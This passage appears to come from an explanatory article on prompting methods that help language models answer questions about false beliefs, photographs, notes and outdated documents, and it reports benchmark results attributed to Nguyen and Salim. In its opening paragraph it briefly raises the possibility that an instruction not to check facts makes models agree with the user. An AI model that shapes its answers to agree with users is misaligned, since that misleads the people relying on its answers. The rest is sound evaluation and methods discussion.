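However, the correct answer in this test is always yes. Nguyen and Salim changed the order of the options and found that the models were not simply choosing the first one, but the instruction may still have made them more likely to agree with the user. Questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" would test this, but the researchers leave them for future work. The models also differed widely when given no instruction. Llama 3.3 70B answered 93% of the false-belief questions correctly, and Qwen 3.5 35B only 33%. With the instruction not to check facts, they scored 100% and 96%.

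Nguyen and Salim also tried reducing the model's attention to the claim while it answered. This is closer to salience reduction than to filtering, because the claim is still in the model's input. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% and lowered its accuracy at recognising false claims only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models improved little or not at all. Telling the model what the question was about worked much better.

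### The photograph and the note under each method

For Mina's keys, the whole truth is in the story, so each method needs only a change of wording. Suppose that the camera takes its picture at 9:01, Mina writes "keys in drawer" on the note at 9:02, and Tom moves the keys at 10:00. The instructions to the model might then be:

| Method | Mina's belief | The photograph | The note |
|---|---|---|---|
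| Filtering | Keep what Mina witnessed | Keep what happened by 9:01 | Keep the words on the note |
| Timestamps | Find when Mina last learned where the keys were | Find where the keys were at 9:01 | Find what the note said at the time in question |
| Chain-of-thought | Reason step by step about Mina | Reason step by step about the picture | Reason step by step about the note |
| PICTURE | State what Mina does not know | State what changed after 9:01 | State what changed after Mina wrote the note |
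| Opinion prompt | Ask what Mina thinks | Ask what somebody who saw only the picture would say | Ask what the note says |

The photograph is harder than the note in one respect, because the story does not state what the photograph shows. The model must infer this from when the picture was taken, and a model that reasons through the events in order may still answer with the shelf, the keys' final location. The PICTURE-style instruction would address this by having the model state that Tom moved the keys after 9:01. The instruction should also lead to the right answer in the control story, where the camera takes its picture after the move, because nothing relevant has changed since.

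To answer a question about the note, the model only has to report its words. Looking up where the keys were at 9:02 would give the wrong answer if the note had been wrong from the start. The opinion prompt suits the note better because it directs the model to the words. For the photograph, the same prompt introduces an imaginary viewer, and the model has to work out what that person would see.

When a document is real, information from the model's training can also interfere with its answers. Suppose a user gives a model a 2020 legal guide containing the rule that courts should defer to federal agencies. A filter can delete every later article about the Supreme Court's 2024 decision ending that doctrine, but a model trained on news of the decision may still use it when the user asks about the guide's contents. Asking explicitly for the guide's position, and telling the model not to check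 whether it is still correct, is more likely to help. If the user wants to know the current law, the model instead needs updated information, such as a statement that the doctrine ended in 2024.
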